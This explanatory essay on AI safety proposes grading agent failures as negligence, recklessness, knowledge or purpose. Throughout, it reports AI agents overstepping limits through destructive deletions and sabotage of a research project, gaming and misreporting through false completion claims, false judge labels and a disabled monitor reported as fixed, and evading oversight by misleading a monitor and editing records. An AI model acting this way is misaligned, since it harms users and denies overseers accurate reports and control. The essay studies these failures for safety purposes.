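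The AISI tests and the Gemini scenario contradict each other less than they seem to. Four Claude models took part in both, some of them as pre-release versions, and neither found covert sabotage by any of the four. AISI did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, three of the four Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, gave false labels in 62–83% of their answers when they worked as judges under the original wording. Whether a model has a clean record on sabotage therefore depends a good deal on whether false labels are counted.

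## Do the grades describe planner failures better than honest versus adversarial?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) state the honest–adversarial split clearly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They count a harm as a mistake if the AI system didn't know its outputs would cause it, and as misalignment if the system knowingly caused it against its developer's intent. For mistakes they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, gradual release and automatic checks on individual actions. For misalignment they recommend the precautions a company would take with an employee it didn't trust, such as limiting what the system can access and monitoring what it does.

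The planner that deleted a customer's backups fits neither description well, since it suspected the harm without being sure of it. But Shah and colleagues use a "very expansive" notion of knowing, which covers a model whose training has left it with an "instinctive" bias. On that reading the planner may be misaligned, and the company should treat it as an adversary even though it hid nothing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and don't cover everything.

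Leaving the middle cases unnamed can make them easier to overlook in a safety analysis. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI agent that writes code at a company called RobotCorp. It allows a 1-in-20,000 chance of harm without human malice, split equally between scheming and mistakes. It analyzes scheming in detail and leaves mistakes to a separate safety case. A reckless agent isn't scheming, so its harms would presumably count as mistakes, and the separate safety case would cover them only if its writer thought of an agent that sees the danger and carries on.

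### One harm at a time

A grade describes one harm, whereas "adversarial" usually describes a whole agent. The contractor who misread his work order was negligent about whose building he demolished and reckless about the man inside, and nobody has to decide whether he is a reckless person. Grading each harm suits language models because their conduct varies a great deal between situations. Several Claude models never covertly sabotaged a research project but often gave false labels when they worked as judges, so calling them either honest or adversarial would be wrong about one of the two jobs.

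Describing the whole agent also makes a single incident harder to interpret. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for scheming in public reports of AI behavior, discusses a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent might be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when uncertain, and calls the boundary between scheming and error "inherently blurred". The boundary is probably blurred partly because these explanations omit another possibility, that the agent understood its instructions, was trying to help and decided the files were worth risking.

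Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar model. According to the assessment, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and its internal activity indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. Such a model is on the user's side and knows that it is breaking the rules. Calling it either "honest" or "adversarial" would leave out one of those facts.

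A reviewer who correctly grades one deletion as reckless still needs reruns to learn how often the planner would do it again. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar point when it criticizes AI researchers for relying on striking anecdotes, and compares them to someone judging a tennis player by a single point. Only a repeated pattern can show whether the player cheats systematically or made one mistake.

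### Different faults, different remedies

Grades are most useful for predicting what will prevent the next failure. In their study of simulated failures, Lynch and colleagues say a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and acts anyway. The 2026 incidents are consistent with this. A notice about permission was nearly enough to prevent failures by Claude Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 mostly ignored signs of danger but usually obeyed an explicit order.

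So supplying the missing facts can correct negligence, but recklessness needs a limit from outside the planner's judgment, such as a rule, a locked folder or a second approval. The limit has to be broad, because a reckless planner will still try to finish its task. When one email provider turned Mythos 5 away, the model tried the next. But its goal did not require hurting anyone, so a harmless way to finish, or permission to stop, may be enough for a reckless planner. The internal research model, for instance, readily abandoned its broken task when it had permission early enough.

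Neither remedy works reliably against purpose. Before Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the fictional research project, it had objected twice, and the project lead had responded by restricting its right to post in the team's discussion channel. Gemini now had both the facts and a limit, but it searched the project's software for another way to intervene and found that the training job would load a saved file without checking whether anyone had approved it. More information about the project would only have helped it find such a gap sooner. A harmless way of finishing the job would not have served its aim either, which was to prevent the job from working.

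This evidence comes from a few models in a few situations, most of them simulated, and the remedies don't always match the grades neatly. Even the order to stop sometimes failed with Mythos 5.

### Why reviewers assume the worst

The best argument for the honest-versus-adversarial split is that a reviewer who prepares for an adversary doesn't have to diagnose the planner. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten smart people checking the actions that a hostile AI proposes. The AI will probably find something harmful that all ten miss. Even if only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI is looking for one of them.

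The essay gives a separate reason that applies even if nobody suspects the planner. Cryptographers design methods as if an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. They do this because a method that works against an eavesdropper also works without one. Likewise, a review process that could stop a hostile planner should also stop a careless one.

This works only if the process is built for the worst case. The Anthropic monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled mainly checked for adversarial planners, and it missed one that wasn't adversarial. A process that judged only the planner's actions, not its reasons, would be closer to what the cryptographers do.

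The essay also warns against assuming the worst about everything. The process that trains a model has no intent to harm anyone, so the concern is how often it produces a dangerous model, whereas with an adversary the concern is whether any opening exists. Similarly, a reviewer checking a careless planner's plans can reasonably ask how many flaws get through and accept a low enough number.

Timing is another argument for the split between honest and adversarial. A reviewer may have only a few minutes to judge a plan, but most of the evidence for a grade comes from rerunning and questioning the planner after it has acted. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first account of what its models had believed. Even people who are told exactly what someone was thinking often confuse knowledge with recklessness.

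The timing argument is weaker for machines than for people, though. A company may run thousands of copies of the same planner, so the grade of one failure is evidence about the next plan from every copy. The reviewer still can't grade the plan on the screen, but can know that this model has a record of noticing risks and going ahead. The record becomes less useful when the developer releases a new model.

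### Flaws that reviewers have selected

A third argument for the split is that an honest planner's flaws can be as hard to catch as an adversary's. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others.

Suppose a planner writes 5,000 plans, of which 100 contain a dangerous flaw. Its reviewers spot 90 and miss ten. The developer then trains the planner on the reviewers' decisions until it stops making the 90 mistakes they can see. The reviewers now catch none of the remaining flaws, the same result they would get against an adversary. They may conclude that the planner has become safe because they haven't found a flaw in months.

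But ten dangerous plans still get through, the same number as before the training. In this example the training has only made the danger harder to measure. It would make matters worse if it also taught the planner new ways of looking good without being good.

That seems to happen. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes extensive work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts, claimed to have finished, and wrote reports that convinced other AI systems reviewing the work. Runs that cheated looked better even though they accomplished less. Occasionally a report fooled even a reviewer told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

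The essay attributes this mainly to training that rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to check, not to a coherent hostile goal or intentional sabotage. The models usually admitted at once that they hadn't finished when asked. Newer models may do better, and the essay's author gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. The evidence is one researcher's experience, on tasks harder than most people give an AI system.

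Flaws left over from training differ from planted ones in two ways. An adversary picks flaws that are both damaging and hard to see, while a leftover flaw may do a lot of damage or very little. A new reviewer whose judgments were never used in training also has a fair chance of catching a leftover flaw, but an adversary that knows about the reviewer will try to pick flaws the reviewer would miss.

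So it is sensible to assume the worst of a planner trained for years on human approval, even if it has no hostile aim. But that doesn't justify treating every such planner as if it were searching for the reviewer's weak spots. If a planner isn't doing that, a second reviewer could remove most of the flaws the first one missed, even if the second reviewer would be nearly useless against a schemer.

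### Are the failures just a mess?

Some researchers doubt that failures will follow any pattern that deserves a name such as "purpose". Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) hot mess theory of intelligence holds that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. In a survey, separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence.

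Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested the idea on models. They asked the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. They call the share of the error due to variance the model's incoherence. It ranges from 0, where the model always fails in the same way, to 1, where its failures have nothing in common.

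Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related attitudes. It was also higher in the longer half of a model's answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect some future failures to look like industrial accidents, such as an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

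If they are right, a patient adversary may be the wrong problem to prepare for. A reviewer would do better to ask for several versions of the same plan and look for disagreements, since averaging several attempts reduced variance in the experiments. An agent usually can't undo a deletion and try again, but a reviewer can compare plans before anyone carries them out.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. The measure describes only the composition of the error, so a very capable model that hardly ever fails could count as highly incoherent because its few failures vary. The essay also argues that the "Hot Mess" paper in effect assumes away models that scheme deceptively. One of the paper's authors replied, conceding that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy and that "coherence" had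 been a confusing word. But the author defended the paper and said a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want.

A simple case shows why that answer is incomplete. Suppose a planner should never delete a customer's folder but does so in a share p of its runs. If we score a deletion as 1 and no deletion as 0, and use squared error, the error is p, the bias² is p² and the variance is p − p². The incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is 1 − p. A planner that deletes the folder in one run out of ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, whatever its reasons were. Someone who deliberately poisons one dinner guest in ten would get the same score, and a schemer that acts only when it thinks nobody is watching could score about as high.

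The measure therefore tracks how regularly a failure occurs, but not what the planner noticed or wanted at the time. A planner that sees the risk in every run and goes ahead in half of them is reckless each time it goes ahead. Conversely, Mythos 5 continued its attack on the maintainer in all 25 reruns with corrected notes, yet it seems to have had no aim beyond the exercise.

The experiments also used models from the summer of 2025, which are now old, but their finding about long tasks is still a good reason to expect a planner that works for thirty hours to fail in more ways than one that works for ten minutes. Another commenter on the critique added that incoherence isn't the same as safety, because a less coherent agent could still overpower a more coherent one if it were sufficiently more intelligent. Hägele and colleagues say much the same about accidents, and they still worry about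 one kind of consistent failure, in which a model pursues a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it by mistake. Redwood Research's essay gives this explanation for models that aim to look successful.

### Harm and concealment

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The grades describe whether a planner missed, accepted or wanted a harm, while "adversarial" describes its attitude toward its reviewer. People who defend the honest-versus-adversarial split mostly worry that review will fail, and it can fail for reasons that have little to do with the grade.

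Several of the researchers already separate causing harm from concealing it. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment explicitly includes a system that causes harm without trying to hide it. Lynch and colleagues count covert sabotage separately from interventions that the model disclosed. The grid below makes the same separation for all four grades. Its middle column is for planners whose accounts mislead the reviewer without any clear sign that they meant to. Entries that begin with "a planner" are hypothetical.

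| Grade | The record shows the problem | The record misleads | The planner hides the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote that its target was real and didn't ask about permission | A planner whose remaining mistakes are the ones its reviewers overlook | A planner that loses data through an oversight and then deletes the error log |
| Recklessness | A planner that writes that a folder may hold backups, then deletes it | Claude Mythos 5 uploading its package, with reasoning that persuaded a monitor | Claude Mythos 5 attacking the maintainer, when it edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
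| Knowledge | A planner that announces it is about to destroy the only copy, and does | Perhaps the agents that called unfinished work finished and admitted the gap when asked | A planner that destroys the only copy to free space and leaves this out of its report |
| Purpose | Models that blocked the research project and told the team | A planner that pursues its own aim and argues sincerely that its instructions allow it | Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced the file and reported success |

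Only the bottom right corner matches the usual picture of an adversary. The other planners in the right-hand column also work against somebody's review, but they didn't aim to cause harm. Concealment is always deliberate, so the negligent planner that deletes the log was careless about the harm but deleted the log on purpose. It also matters who the planner is hiding from. Mythos 5 disguised its conduct from the maintainer, but AISI could read its reasoning.

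Planners that cause harm purposely but openly are fairly common, at least in simulations. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the research project and told the team in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent publicly used harm as a means by publishing an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

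These planners can do serious damage, but a reviewer can see what they are doing and stop them, so it is worth reading their work carefully. That may not be true of Gemini. The planners still need limits on what they can do alone, because they may block a job before telling the team.

However, open sabotage can still go unnoticed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to avoid detection. A human auditor working with an automated assistant correctly distinguished all three from two harmless models. On its own, the assistant identified only one of the three. It had found clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing about 2,100 transcripts. One of the saboteurs, when asked to repair a safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks and reported that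 the service was fixed, so it was not entirely overt.

The reckless but persuasive planner is the harder case for the honest-versus-adversarial split. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight in the four break-ins it disclosed, so a reviewer who asked only whether Mythos 5 was hostile would have counted it as honest and trusted the same explanations that misled the monitor. A reviewer has to know both what the planner would do about a risk and whether its account can be trusted. The grades cover only the first, and the split tends to treat a friendly planner's account as reliable.

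### What a better diagnosis is worth

Some rough numbers can show when grading a planner is worthwhile. Suppose a planner has just deleted something it shouldn't have, and the same situation will come up again next week. If nobody deals with the cause, the planner will repeat the deletion at a cost of 50. The company has three remedies. Giving the planner the missing facts costs 1 and cures negligence. Setting outside limits costs 4 and cures both negligence and recklessness. Discarding the planner's work and doing the job some other way costs 20 and works whatever the fault was.

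The company thinks there is a 60% chance that the planner was negligent, a 30% chance that it was reckless and a 10% chance that it acted on purpose. (Knowledge is left out to keep the arithmetic short, and would probably call for the same limits as recklessness.) The expected costs are

facts: 1 + (0.3 + 0.1) × 50 = 21

limits: 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 9

discarding: 20

A reviewer who considers only honest mistakes and adversaries would compare supplying the facts with discarding the planner, find them almost equal and narrowly choose to discard it. Including recklessness as a middle category adds the option of limits, which cost less than half as much. The company can benefit from this option without knowing which grade applies, as long as it knows that recklessness is possible and that limits work on it.

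Limits remain the best choice until the chance of purpose passes 32%, because 4 + 0.32 × 50 = 20. If the loss from a repeat were 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 1.6%. The table uses the original chances and varies only the loss from a repeat.

| Cost of a repeat | Supply facts | Set outside limits | Discard the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 21 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 401 | 104 | 20 |

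With these chances, supplying facts is best when the loss from a repeat is below 10, discarding is best when that loss is above 160, and the middle remedy is best in between. For a planner that tidies a shared calendar, a reviewer may as well supply the facts. For one that controls a hospital's drug pumps, the worst-case reviewers are right that a 10% chance of purpose is far too high, and it hardly matters how the other 90% is divided among the other grades.

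The calculation assumes that limits always work on a negligent or reckless planner. But limits can forbid only what somebody has thought of, and the flaws that survive training tend to be ones nobody thought of. If a repeat means a loss of 50, discarding is better when more than about 24% of negligent and reckless repeats get past the limits.

A diagnosis can still be valuable when the stakes are high, but it has to be very accurate. If the company knew the true grade for certain, it would pay 1, 4 or 20 depending on the grade, an average of 3.8. That would save 5.2 when a repeat costs 50 and 16.2 when it costs 1,000. Real tests make errors, and which errors matter depends on the stakes.

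At a cost of 50, the company would set limits without a test, so a test for purpose helps only if a positive result is strong enough evidence to justify discarding the work. A test that catches 85% of purposeful planners can wrongly accuse up to about 20% of the others and still be useful. At a cost of 1,000, the company would discard the work without a test, so a test helps only if a negative result lowers the chance of purpose below 1.6%. That requires catching more than about 85% of purposeful planners, even if the test never accuses any of the others. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught three out of three, but a method that catches only 70% would do as well about a third of the time. The three models also weren't trained to hide.

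Evidence from one failure is easier to use. If the reviewer finds the line where the planner wrote that the folder might hold the only copy, that rules out negligence and leaves a 75% chance of recklessness and a 25% chance of purpose. Supplying facts would then have an expected loss of 51, which is worse than doing nothing. Limits would have an expected loss of 16.5, still slightly less than discarding the work.

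Suppose the reviewer then finds that the planner left the deletion out of its report. If purposeful planners do this at least one and a half times as often as reckless ones, the chance that this planner acted purposefully rises above 32%, and the company should discard the work.
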